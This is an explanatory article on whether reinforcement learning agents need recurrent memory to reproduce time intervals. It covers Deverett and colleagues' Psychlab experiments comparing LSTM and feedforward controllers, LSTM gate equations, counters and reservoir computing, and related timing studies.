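# Recurrent and feedforward controllers, and whether an agent needs memory to time an interval

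## What does it mean for a controller to have memory?

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most such agents today run on neural networks. When the agent works from images, the first layers of its network turn each picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer produces an action. The controller is the part in between. A feedforward controller computes its output from the current input alone. A recurrent controller also takes in its own activations from the previous step, so an event that has left the screen can still affect what the agent does. A feedforward agent lacks only one of the several things "memory" can mean, although researchers usually describe only recurrent agents as having memory.

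### The agent and its surroundings

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the standard set-up as a loop. On each step, the agent receives an input that gives some indication of the state of its environment, then chooses an action. The action changes that state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the change was. The agent is never told which action would have been best, so it has to find out by trying.

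The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the long-run total of reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, which is then r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Many tasks are divided into episodes, and the environment resets at the end of each one.

The environment state is everything about the agent's surroundings that affects what happens next. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give a test for whether a description of the state is complete: if you know the description and the coming actions, knowing earlier states doesn't help you predict the future. The agent's input at each step is an observation, which may contain much less than the state. A chess player can see nearly the whole state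 of the game on the board, but a card player can't see what is in a face-down discard pile.

The agent's own body counts as part of the environment state. For example, after a network issues a command to turn a camera left, the camera points left whether or not the network stores a record of the command, and the camera's direction affects what the agent sees next.

### What each controller computes

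Let o_t be the observation at step t and a_t the action. The feedforward controller is then

a_t ~ π(o_t)

where π(o_t) is a probability distribution over actions that the network computes from the observation, and the sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from that distribution. A rule of this form is a memoryless policy. The recurrent controller takes two lines:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

a_t ~ π(h_t)

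The hidden state, h_t, is a list of numbers that the network computes at every step from the new observation and the previous hidden state. After three steps, it is h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, o_1), o_2), o_3). This expression includes the first observation, o_1, so o_1 can affect the third action even when o_3 contains no trace of it. The feedforward formula for the third action does not include o_1.

Recurrent designs share the same principle but vary in the details. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, feed the agent's latest action into the update along with the observation. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the best-known recurrent network, adds a stored cell state and learned gates that control what enters and leaves it.

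According to the textbook account, h_t should contain a belief, meaning the probability of each possible environment state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy that acts on this belief can do as well as one that acts on the full history. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the hidden state needs only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. For an agent that has to wait a certain time and then act, that part might be a single number.

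A recurrent controller takes in one step at a time, as a simple feedforward network does, but its hidden state carries information from earlier steps. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's context length as the number of steps it can process at once, which is one for both kinds of network. A designer can give a feedforward network a longer context by stacking the last few frames into one input. This is common practice for Atari video games, where four frames reveal which way a ball is moving. At 60 frames a second, however, four frames cover a fifteenth of a second, which is little use to an agent that must measure a whole second.

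### When two moments look the same

An environment is partially observable when the observation leaves out something about the state that affects what happens next. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's example is an agent going from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it will probably end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Because the observation is the same, a memoryless agent must choose its move from the same distribution, π(hall), in both places. If it always makes the same move, it will get stuck in one of them forever. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that the best memoryless policy is to choose randomly, going east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6, and west otherwise, which brings the agent to the printer after some wandering. With a record of its earlier actions and observations, the agent could tell the two halls apart.

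Such a confusion can reduce an agent's total reward by an arbitrarily large amount. Singh and colleagues show this with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the two actions swap effects. An agent that can see the state earns R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). A memoryless agent that always picks A at best earns R once and then loses R at every later step, for a total of R − γR/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and −8. Tossing a coin at each step gives an average total of 0, and the gaps between all these totals grow in proportion to R.

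However, the agent can get around this by alternating A, B, A, B, without ever finding out which state it is in. At worst its first choice is wrong and every later one is right. Singh and colleagues exclude this policy from their study of memoryless agents because, they say, a rule that changes with time "requires the memory of time elapsed". Alternating requires only one bit of memory, to track whether the current step is odd or even, but a memoryless policy can't store that bit.

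How much a real agent loses without memory depends on the task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *The act of remembering* that memoryless policies are optimal and efficient to learn when the observation shows the whole state. In a simulated drug-dosing task in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), recurrent and memoryless agents ended with similar performance when they could see everything, but the recurrent agents did far better when the readings were noisy and incomplete. Even so, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable domains, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*.

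A recurrent agent's better performance also doesn't prove that memory produced it. Tao and colleagues trained agents to move simulated bodies and hid some of the body's readings from the recurrent agents. On several bodies, these agents still beat memoryless agents that had all the readings, so making up for missing information cannot fully explain their advantage. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better test is to keep the learner the same and vary how much of the state it can see. If seeing more doesn't improve performance, the task is a poor place to look for the benefits of memory.

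### Three things called memory

Cherepanov and colleagues rightly complain that "memory" has no agreed definition in reinforcement learning. The term is used for at least three things, which differ in where the information is stored and how long it lasts.

One is the network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts over many episodes. They hold whatever those episodes had in common: that a certain flash marks the start of a wait, say, or that looking at a certain target ends the trial. Cherepanov and colleagues borrow the psychologists' term "procedural memory" for skills that carry over from one episode to another, as opposed to facts that an agent picks up and uses within a single episode. Weights are a poor place for such facts. Training changes them slowly, on the evidence of many trials, and a trained agent that is merely performing its task has the same weights at the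 end of a trial as at the beginning. They can encode how to time an interval in general but they cannot record how long the present one has lasted. (Some training methods also keep a store of past experience, the replay buffer, from which the learning algorithm draws examples. This too serves to improve the weights, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) keeps the word "memory" for the recurrent state precisely to avoid confusing the two.)

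A recurrent network also carries activations from step to step within an episode. These activations, h_t in the formula, are its internal memory. A feedforward network often has just as many activations, but it computes them from scratch for each observation and discards them before the next.

Information about the episode can also be stored outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier, and gives examples such as the folded corner of a page, a string around a finger, and footprints in snow. A reader who finds the folded corner can be certain that the page was once unfolded, and doesn't need to have remembered the page number. This external memory works only if the earlier event changed the environment state, the change lasts, and it shows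 up in a later observation, so footprints don't help a robot whose only camera points forward. The agent's weights must also encode a way to use the trace.

The feedforward controller, a_t ~ π(o_t), can use the weights in π and any traces in the surroundings that appear in o_t, but it has no h_{t-1}. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) write in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* that a feedforward agent "must rely explicitly on the state of the environment" to select its actions. This restricts the agent but leaves open what the environment's state may contain, which the agent's own actions can affect.

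### Why timing seems to need memory

Interval timing is the measurement or production of a duration. Flynn, Tandon and Shouval (2014) put its range at hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds in *Neural representation of interval timing using electrocorticography*, while the review *Time in mind* gives seconds to minutes. People and animals time intervals constantly as they move, follow speech and make decisions. Unlike vision and hearing, which rely on the eyes and the cochlea, time perception seems to have no dedicated organ, as *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* observes.

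A still scene also does not show elapsed time. A photograph of an empty room does not show whether someone left it two seconds ago or ten. A memoryless policy therefore times intervals badly. Suppose an agent must press a button one second after a flash, acts 60 times a second, and sees a blank screen while it waits. Every frame of the wait looks the same, so the agent has the same probability p of pressing at each one. The probability that the press comes at the nth frame is (1 − p)^{n−1}p. The average wait is 1/p frames, so training can get the average right by settling on p = 1/60. But the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, which is almost 60 frames, as large as the average itself, and the most likely frame for the press is the first. The agent presses within eight frames of the target only about one time in ten.

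The problem is harder if the required wait differs from trial to trial and the agent can learn it only by watching an earlier interval of the same length. The value of p would then have to depend on an interval that has ended and left nothing on the screen.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a toy problem that isolates the difficulty. The agent starts in a place where it can stay, for no reward, or jump, for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and receives a reward of −1 at every further step until the episode ends. The best strategy is to jump on the last step. In a ten-step episode, this gives a total reward of 1, while jumping on the first step gives 1 − 9 = −8. An agent with no indication of the time can do no better than stay put, for a total reward of 0.

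Pardo and colleagues propose adding the remaining time to the observation. Even without a recurrent network, the agent can then learn to stay until the last step and jump, because it only has to react to the time it currently observes.

The case for memory depends on the scene staying the same while time passes. A designer can change that by putting a clock on the screen. An agent may also be able to change it, if it can move something, such as its own gaze, in a way that it can later observe. When Deverett and colleagues trained agents to reproduce intervals, a feedforward agent learned the task by moving its gaze so that the gaze's position recorded the time. Does an agent need memory inside its controller to time an interval, or only a record somewhere that it can read? If either is enough, how could an observer find out which one a trained agent is using?

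## Which agents learned to reproduce a time interval, and how well?

Deverett and colleagues trained two agents to reproduce time intervals, to find out which parts of an agent are necessary for timing. Each agent observed the interval between two flashes and then had to wait equally long. The agents differed only in their controller, which was an LSTM in one and a feedforward network in the other. Both learned the task. The recurrent agent became almost perfect, while the feedforward agent learned more slowly and remained less precise.

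### One trial

The agents worked in Psychlab, a simulated psychology laboratory that Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues introduced in *Psychlab* (2018). It is part of DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world that the agent sees in the first person. The agent stands on a platform in front of a large computer monitor and answers by looking at things. It can look at any part of the monitor, or away from it at the ground or the sky, and its whole view shifts when its gaze turns.

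A trial begins when the agent looks at a cross in the centre of the monitor. The Go target, a green square, then appears elsewhere on the monitor. After a short delay, a red Ready cue flashes, followed later by a yellow Set cue. The time between the two cues is the sample interval. The agent then has to wait for the same length of time and look at the Go target, which ends the trial. If the cues come 60 frames apart, for instance, its gaze should reach the target 60 frames after the Set cue. The production interval is the time from the Set cue until the gaze reaches the target. Each action moves the gaze only a little, so the agent has to start moving it before the time is up.

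For each trial, the program randomly picks one of ten sample intervals, from 10 to 100 frames in increments of 10. At 60 frames per second, they last from 167 to 1,667 milliseconds. For the agent, an interval is just a number of steps, though the conversion to milliseconds makes the task look like an animal experiment. Leibo and colleagues point out that human response times measured in steps would change if the program ran at 30 steps per second, so only qualitative comparisons between people and agents make sense. An episode ends after 300 seconds or 50 trials, whichever comes first.

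The task closely follows one that Jazayeri and Shadlen taught to monkeys in *A neural mechanism for sensing and reproducing a time interval* (2015), while recording from the parietal cortex. Leibo and colleagues consider monkeys a closer comparison for these agents than people, because an experimenter can explain a task to a person but has to teach it to a monkey or an agent through rewards. They also explain that such a simple task is useful because a high score in a rich game world reveals little about what an agent has learned. Success there usually depends on several abilities at once, and different strategies can lead to it, whereas psychologists designed their laboratory tasks to isolate one ability at a time. The interval task isolates timing fairly well, but it still turned out to have more than one solution.

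### Which answers earned a reward

The agent earns a reward if its production interval, t_p, is close enough to the sample interval, t_s:

|t_p − t_s| < γ_s(α + βt_s)

The right-hand side is the tolerance, the size of error at which the reward stops. α is a fixed number of frames, and β widens the tolerance for longer intervals. The monkey experiment used a factor like β because animals' timing errors grow with the interval, a pattern called scalar variability. Deverett and colleagues usually set α to 8 frames and β to zero, so their agents had the same tolerance, in frames, for every interval. A reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper had worried that a widening tolerance could itself produce larger errors at long intervals, but this can't happen when β is zero.

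The factor γ_s makes the task harder as an episode goes on. For each of the ten sample intervals, it starts at 2.5, falls to 1.5 after the agent has earned two rewards at that interval, and falls to 0 after two more. The first value gives a tolerance of 2.5 × 8 = 20 frames, so an agent that has observed a 100-frame interval earns a reward if it waits between 81 and 119 frames. After a 10-frame interval, any wait under 30 frames earns a reward. The second value narrows the tolerance to 12 frames, so after a 100-frame interval the agent must wait between 89 and 111 frames.

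The final value of γ_s, 0, is puzzling because the rule then requires an error smaller than zero, which even a perfect answer cannot satisfy. Deverett and colleagues do not explain this. If they applied the rule literally, an agent could earn at most four rewards per interval in an episode, or 40 in all. But they found that their results held for a wide range of curriculum settings, so the conclusions probably don't depend on the final value of γ_s.

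An agent can earn some reward under this rule without measuring the sample interval. If it always waits 55 frames and the tolerance is 20 frames, it is right when the sample interval is 40, 50, 60 or 70 frames, which is four trials in ten. With a tolerance of 12 frames, the best fixed wait is about 50 frames, which succeeds in three trials in ten. How an agent's wait changes with the sample interval is therefore better evidence of timing than its reward. Deverett and colleagues plotted the wait against the sample interval for each trained agent.

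The reward also gives the agent little information about its mistakes. It comes only at the end of a trial, and its absence does not indicate whether the agent was early or late. In their Psychlab experiments, Leibo and colleagues tried adding small rewards for intermediate steps, such as looking at the central cross, and penalties for wrong answers. Both made learning slower and less stable than a single reward for a correct trial.

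### Two agents with one different part

Both agents process each frame in the same way. The frame first passes through a residual network, a stack of image-processing layers with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep stacks easier to train. The network has three blocks, with 16, 32 and 32 feature maps, which mark where certain patterns occur in the frame. Each block halves the width and height, so the last maps are coarse but still show roughly where things are. A layer of 256 units then turns these maps into a list of numbers for the controller.

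The controller, whether LSTM or feedforward, has 128 units and feeds two outputs, the policy and the baseline. The policy gives a probability for each possible small eye movement. The baseline estimates how much reward is still to come, and the learning algorithm uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

Deverett and colleagues trained both agents with IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture). In this method, many copies of the agent, called actors, perform the task in parallel and send records of their observations, actions and rewards to a central learner, which updates the weights and sends them back. The study used 200 actors, and the learner computed each update from 32 records of 100 frames each.

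Because the learner keeps changing the weights, the records it receives come from slightly outdated policies. IMPALA corrects for this, as Deverett and colleagues describe in their appendix, by weighting each action by the ratio

π(a_t|x_t) / μ(a_t|x_t)

where x_t is the agent's input at step t, π is the learner's current policy and μ is the policy that the actor was following. An action that the current policy would choose more often than the old one therefore counts for more, up to a ceiling that stops a few unusual actions from dominating an update.

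Two training settings, which were the same for both agents, make long intervals harder to learn: the discount factor and the length of a training record. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its full value, and one 200 steps away for about 13%. On a trial with the longest sample interval, about 200 frames separate the Ready cue from a correct answer. That is twice the length of a training record, so no single record contains the whole trial. When a record ends before the reward arrives, the learner has to use the baseline's estimate in place of the reward.

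### The recurrent agent

Deverett and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times with different random seeds. The recurrent agent reached near-perfect accuracy, with an average production interval that matched the sample interval at all ten lengths.

The recurrent agent could have reproduced the training intervals by memorising ten separate waits and when to use each one. To check, Deverett and colleagues gave the trained agent new sample intervals, some between the training intervals and some outside their range. An agent that had memorised its waits could answer a 45-frame interval with its wait for 40 or 50 frames and be wrong by only five, but it would have no suitable wait for an interval well beyond 100 frames. The recurrent agent reproduced both kinds of new interval, so it had learned a general rule for timing. Activity in its LSTM rises during the sample interval and falls back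 during the wait, much like a counter.

### The feedforward agent

The feedforward agent also learned the task, which Deverett and colleagues call "somewhat surprising" given that nothing in its design stores the past. Its average production intervals followed the sample intervals closely over most of the range. An agent that always waited the same time or looked at the target at random moments could not do this. The feedforward agent timed the intervals by moving its gaze along a regular path.

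The feedforward agent needed more training than the recurrent agent, and its answers to the same sample interval varied more from trial to trial. Their standard deviation was roughly 16 to 22 frames, or about 270 to 370 milliseconds, and grew with the interval. That spread is large compared with the tolerances. If an agent's errors follow a bell curve centred on the correct time, with a standard deviation of 20 frames, it will come within 20 frames about two times in three, and within 12 frames a little less than half the time.

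The agent's timing was very imprecise for short intervals. At 10 frames, or a sixth of a second, the standard deviation of its responses was larger than the interval itself, while at 100 frames it was only about a fifth of the interval. The agent could still tell a long interval from a short one. On longer intervals, it was also far more precise than an agent that responds with a fixed probability at each frame, whose responses would vary about three times as much for an average wait of 60 frames.

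The feedforward agent also made systematic errors, waiting too long after the shortest sample intervals and not long enough after the longest. This bias gives the plot of produced against sample intervals a flattened S shape. People and monkeys show a similar bias, and Deverett and colleagues fitted the agent's answers with an earlier psychophysical model of human and monkey timing. The bias can be reasonable for an agent that measures time poorly. If it can't distinguish an interval of 90 frames from one of 100, and no interval in training was longer than 100, waiting slightly less than 100 frames is a sensible compromise.

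The feedforward agent did worse than the recurrent agent on sample intervals that had not occurred in training. Within the trained range, it waited about as long as the interval it had just observed, but it had not learned to do this as a general rule.

The evidence for these differences is uneven. The learning curves summarise all 15 training runs, but the growth of the spread with the interval was measured in three runs. The distributions of answers come from one actor over the last 60,000 trials. Those trials are enough to describe how a trained agent behaves, but they are weaker evidence of how much trained agents differ from one another.

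### Changing the size and type of controller

Both controllers have 128 units, but a standard LSTM of that size has about 197,000 adjustable numbers, while a single feedforward layer has about 33,000. The LSTM has more because it needs four sets of weights, three for its gates and one for the new content of its cell state, and each set takes in the units' previous activations as well as the 256 inputs. The recurrent agent might therefore have done better simply because its controller could represent more complicated rules.

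Deverett and colleagues tested whether size explained the recurrent agent's advantage by shrinking the LSTM to 8 units and enlarging the feedforward controller to 512. Neither change had much effect on performance. By the same arithmetic, the small LSTM has about 8,500 adjustable numbers and the large feedforward layer about 132,000. The recurrent agent therefore kept its advantage with a controller about fifteen times smaller than the feedforward agent's, so size is an unlikely explanation.

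The LSTM's particular design is not essential either. Deverett and colleagues replaced it with three other recurrent networks:

- A vanilla RNN, the simplest kind, which computes its new activations directly from the old ones and the current input, without gates.
- A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, which has gates like an LSTM's but no separate cell state.
- A relational memory core, which keeps several stored lists of numbers and lets them exchange information at each step.

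All three learned the task, though the vanilla RNN and the relational memory core showed some bias in their answers. The relational memory core is the most elaborate of the three, which suggests that a more complicated memory does not necessarily make timing more accurate. An LSTM whose random initial weights never changed learned the task as well as the ordinary one, so the recurrent weights did not need training.

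The size test doesn't explain why the feedforward agent stopped improving where it did. A reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' work asked whether any weights would let a feedforward network time accurately on this task, or whether such weights exist but training settles on a poorer strategy first. Adding units addresses only part of this question, since a larger network can get stuck in the same strategy. To answer it, someone would have to build a better feedforward policy by hand or find one with a different training method.

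Changing the controller also changes how an agent learns. A recurrent agent can use backpropagation through time, which passes errors back through the network's earlier steps and helps link the Ready cue to a later reward. A feedforward agent has to rely on the reinforcement learning algorithm alone for credit assignment. When Deverett and colleagues trained the agents on chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent did much worse but the recurrent agent did not. Slower learning by the feedforward agent may therefore partly reflect a harder learning problem, not only a lack of memory.

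### One task, and a gaze free to move

These results come from a single timing task in a very plain setting. Deverett and colleagues built other timing tasks for future study. The October 2019 entry in Google DeepMind's *Releases* for DeepMind Lab lists them as cued temporal production, temporal bisection and temporal discrimination, alongside "ready_set_go", which is evidently the reproduction task. In bisection and discrimination, the agent has to judge a duration instead of producing one, so it would have to use a measured time differently to succeed. Deverett and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether agents time intervals the same way in richer worlds, where timing is only a means to another goal.

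The most important limitation is that the agents could move their gaze during the sample interval. Each trial begins with the agent looking at the central cross, but the agent does not have to keep looking there. Another reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' work pointed out that most eye-movement experiments on people or animals would require the subject to hold its gaze still, and proposed the same restriction as a control.

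The feedforward agent can move its gaze, so it can avoid looking at an unchanging scene, from which a memoryless policy cannot tell how much time has passed. The recurrent agent could also move its gaze but made little use of this, keeping it near the cross until the Set cue and then moving it steadily towards the target. The comparison shows that a controller without internal memory can reproduce intervals when the agent can move and observe the result, but it does not test whether such a controller could do so while looking at a still scene.

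## How does a recurrent controller hold a past event and count time?

The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the cross until the Set cue, so its view was almost the same after 20 frames as after 90. The record of elapsed time therefore had to be in its LSTM. An LSTM can keep such a record because each of its units contains a cell, a number that carries over from one frame to the next until the network changes it.

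### The gates of an LSTM

At each step, the LSTM receives x_t, the list of numbers that the vision layers compute from the current observation, and h_{t-1}, its own previous output. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give the standard equations:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)

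q_t = σ(W_q x_t + U_q h_{t-1} + b_q)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t

h_t = q_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

Training sets the weights W and U and the constants b. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The sign ∘ means that the network multiplies two lists entry by entry, so every cell has its own gates. (Most texts write the output gate as o_t, which is also the usual symbol for the observation.)

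The fifth equation determines what each cell remembers. The forget gate, f_t, is the fraction of its old content that a cell keeps. The candidate, c̃_t, is new content, and the input gate, i_t, determines how much of it the cell adds. The output gate, q_t, determines how much of the cell's content reaches h_t, which feeds the agent's policy and the gates at the next step. A cell with a closed output gate can hold information for a while without affecting what the agent does.

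The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. *LSTM* (2015), which compares many variants, describes the commonly used version as the original design plus later changes by Felix Gers and others.

### Storing a single cue

Suppose one cell records that the Ready cue has flashed. At the flash, its input gate opens fully and the candidate is 1, so the cell's content becomes 1. On later frames the input gate is shut, and the forget gate multiplies the content by its value f each time, so the content is f^n after n frames. After 100 frames, almost nothing remains if f is 0.9, 0.37 remains if f is 0.99, and 0.90 remains if f is 0.999. The forget gate never quite reaches 1 because σ only approaches it. A total input of about 4.6 gives 0.99, and about 6.9 gives 0.999.

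The input gate has to be just as precise. If it stays open by 0.01 and the candidate is 1 on every frame, an empty cell with a forget gate of 0.99 fills to 0.63 in 100 frames and then looks much like a cell that has stored a cue.

A forget gate near 1 also helps the network learn to store the cue. During backpropagation through time, the part of the error that passes back through the cell state to the flash shrinks by the same factor, f^n. With f = 0.999, 90% of it remains after 100 frames.

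A cell that forgets slowly can serve as a crude clock. With a forget gate of 0.99, its content falls from 1 to 0.90 after 10 frames, 0.55 after 60 and 0.37 after 100, so the level shows how long ago the cue came.

### Counting up to Set and back down to zero

Weiss and colleagues show that a cell can also work as a counter, if its gates take these values:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate |
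|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | any |
| Count up | 1 | 1 | positive |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | negative |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 0 | any |

To reproduce an interval, the controller can add a candidate of 0.01 to its count on every frame after the Ready cue. If Set comes 60 frames later, the count is then 0.60. From Set onwards the candidate is −0.01, so the count returns to zero after another 60 frames, and the agent looks at the target. For a 90-frame interval, the count rises to 0.90 and then returns to zero. The same rule works for every interval, including those that never occurred in training.

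The counter needs a second cell to control whether it counts up or down. In a 60-frame trial, the count is 0.30 both 30 frames after Ready and 30 frames after Set, and the screen looks the same at both moments. A cell like the one in the first example can store the Set cue and, through h_{t-1}, turn the candidate negative. The second cell also prevents the agent from responding at the start of the trial, when the count is also zero. If the gaze takes 15 frames to reach the target, it should start moving when the count has fallen to 0.15.

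Counting down to zero is also easier than comparing two counts. The rest of the network receives the count only through tanh, which flattens large values, so counts of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999. But a positive count is always distinguishable from zero.

Training can find solutions like this. A common test is to have a network recognise strings of n As followed by n Bs, which is interval reproduction with letters in place of frames. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) plots the cell state of a successful LSTM during this task. Each A moves the state by a constant step of about 0.4. At the first B, the state jumps sideways to a different part of the plot and starts moving back. The jump corresponds to the cell that stores Set, and the steps to the counter.

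A memoryless policy can't time an interval while the screen is still, but a still screen may help a recurrent controller count. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) argues that a long run of the same symbol pushes an LSTM's activations towards fixed values, which keeps its gates steady and its counting steps equal. A run of identical frames should have the same effect.

### The counter in the trained agent

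Deverett and colleagues looked for such a counter in their recurrent agent. They averaged the cell states of all 128 units over trials with the same sample interval, then summarised them with their first principal component, the weighted sum of the units that captures the most variation. This component rises steadily from Ready until Set, then takes about as long to fall back to its starting value. When the curves are lined up at Set, those for longer intervals start from a higher point. These different heights are evidence that the agent counts down, rather than letting its activity fall from a fixed height at different speeds.

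However, the component is a sum over many cells, so no single cell has to behave like it. Finding out whether the agent depends on this activity requires separate experiments that silence particular units.

Deverett and colleagues plotted the agent's gaze paths, averaged over rewarded trials, for four training runs, and these paths support the same account. The gaze moves steadily in a straight line after Set, so the agent could use its position to track how much of the wait has passed. But the agent can't get the length of the interval from its gaze, because the gaze is in roughly the same place at Set every time.

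A reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' paper predicted that a recurrent agent would do just as well if it had to hold its gaze still until Set. The paper does not report that test.

### An LSTM with random weights

Deverett and colleagues froze an LSTM at its random initial weights and trained only the layers before and after it. The network still succeeded, which seems odd if timing requires a carefully adjusted counter.

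The general method is called reservoir computing. *Reservoir Computing for Fast, Simplified Reinforcement Learning on Memory Tasks* (McKee, 2024) describes a recurrent layer with fixed weights that turns the history of inputs into a large set of activations, and a decoder that learns to use them. The decoder can combine several units to identify the right moment, even if no single unit marks it.

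For example, suppose the Ready cue sets two cells to 1, and one keeps 0.9 of its content per frame while the other keeps 0.99. Both cells fade, but if the decoder subtracts the faster-fading cell from the slower one, the result is 0 at the cue, rises to a peak of 0.71 at frame 25 and falls to 0.37 by frame 100. An agent can time a 25-frame wait by acting at the peak. With 128 cells that respond in different ways, a decoder has many more curves to combine.

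Random weights don't guarantee that any cell fades slowly enough. If every forget gate is near 0.5, a cue shrinks to about a thousandth of its size in ten frames. The trained vision layers may make up for this. Their output, x_t, enters the formula for every gate, so they can learn to produce inputs that push some gates close to 0 or 1, even though the LSTM's weights stay fixed. Wang, He and Jin (2026) trained agents this way on tasks with images in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, passing errors backwards through a frozen recurrent network to train the vision layers in front of it.

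Wang and colleagues also measured how long frozen networks can store a cue. Their agents saw a single bit at the start of an episode, then only zeros, and had to report the bit at the end. A frozen GRU succeeded every time with delays of up to 128 steps, the same maximum as a trained GRU. A linear recurrent unit reached 256 steps when frozen and 512 when trained.

Storing one bit is easier than counting, and the evidence on counting is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at tasks that required counts. In *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) found that a frozen LSTM could not learn to time intervals in a three-dimensional maze. But their ordinary LSTM didn't learn that task either, so the failure is weak evidence that freezing was the problem. Deverett and colleagues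 reported only the frozen agent's answers, so it is unclear whether it counted as the trained agent did or relied more on its gaze.

### Oscillations and a missing timer

A controller can time a fixed, repeating interval with a cycle instead of a counter, which suits intervals that change from trial to trial. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM agent to watch a video and choose the action "Interval" on every fourth frame. Two units could do this if their activations moved a quarter of the way round a circle at each frame: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). The first unit would then peak on every fourth frame.

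Pednekar and colleagues found activity of this kind in their LSTM. Most of its 256 units rose and fell once every four frames, and the first principal component, which accounted for 56% of the variation, had the same period. The units with the most influence on the "Interval" action oscillated strongly. In a version of the task where a red frame signalled the start, strong oscillations at the target interval appeared only after that frame.

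The agent chooses its action from a weighted sum of these units, so if it acts every four frames, some of them must follow a four-frame pattern. A counter that goes from 1 to 4 and resets would also produce that pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

In a more informative test, the trained agent watched a blank video and still earned the full reward of 5, so it did not need anything on the screen to keep time. It scored 4.35 on a sequence of random frames. Yet agents that trained only on blank, unchanging or random frames never learned the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a coherent video to develop its timekeeping but not to maintain it. However, they gave all the agents the same amount of training, so the agents that failed may have needed more.

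The same group found no clear timer in a more natural task. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup to cook and delivers it for a reward. Each agent is trained with a cooking time of 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps, and nothing shows when the soup is ready. In the harder version, the agent also has to judge, during the first four steps of cooking, whether numbers are below 5.

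Agents with the extra task first tried the oven significantly later than those without it, for all four cooking times. People also wait too long when another task occupies them. But Pednekar and colleagues trained only one agent for each combination of task and cooking time, so their statistical tests, which compare many attempts by these agents, don't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

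The LSTM's activity in these agents showed complicated oscillations that restarted after each delivery. Some matched the cooking time, but Pednekar and colleagues could not link them to timekeeping. They suggest that no counter appeared because timing was only one part of the task and was not rewarded separately.

The task also barely requires timing. Trying the oven too early has no penalty, and an agent without an LSTM succeeded by trying it over and over until the soup came out. The LSTM agents moved around while they waited, so they could have timed the wait partly by following a regular route. *Chronocooked* (2026) extends this kind of kitchen to a wider set of timing tasks, including temporal bisection.

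### A memory for short and long intervals

An LSTM has to learn how fast its cells should fade or count. Kabir and colleagues built a recurrent network, CogRNN, in which these speeds are fixed in advance to cover a wide range. Its first layer consists of units that fade at different rates, each following

F_t = e^{−s}F_{t−1} + x_t

where s is the unit's rate and x_t is the input. A second layer, also with fixed weights, combines units with neighbouring rates, much as the decoder above subtracted a fast cell from a slow one. Each of its units responds most strongly at a particular time after an event, which is k/s steps, where k is a constant that sets how sharp the peaks are. The units therefore become active one after another. Neuroscientists have found "time cells" that do this in the brains of rats and other mammals.

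The peak times are spaced by a constant ratio. Kabir and colleagues used eight, each about 2.7 times the one before: 1, 2.7, 7.2, 19, 52, 139, 373 and 1,000 steps. The width of each peak is proportional to its time, with a standard deviation of a third of the average when k is 8, so the network represents the timing of recent events more precisely than that of distant ones. If every interval becomes 2.7 times longer, the pattern of activity shifts by one unit but otherwise stays the same, which makes long intervals about as easy to learn as short ones.

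Kabir and colleagues tested this with tasks in which agents had to compare or classify intervals, or remember a stimulus. They ran each task at several time scales. In one task, the intervals ranged from 30 to 48 steps in the fastest version and from 300 to 480 in the slowest. CogRNN agents learned at about the same speed at every scale, while how fast LSTM agents learned depended on the scale.

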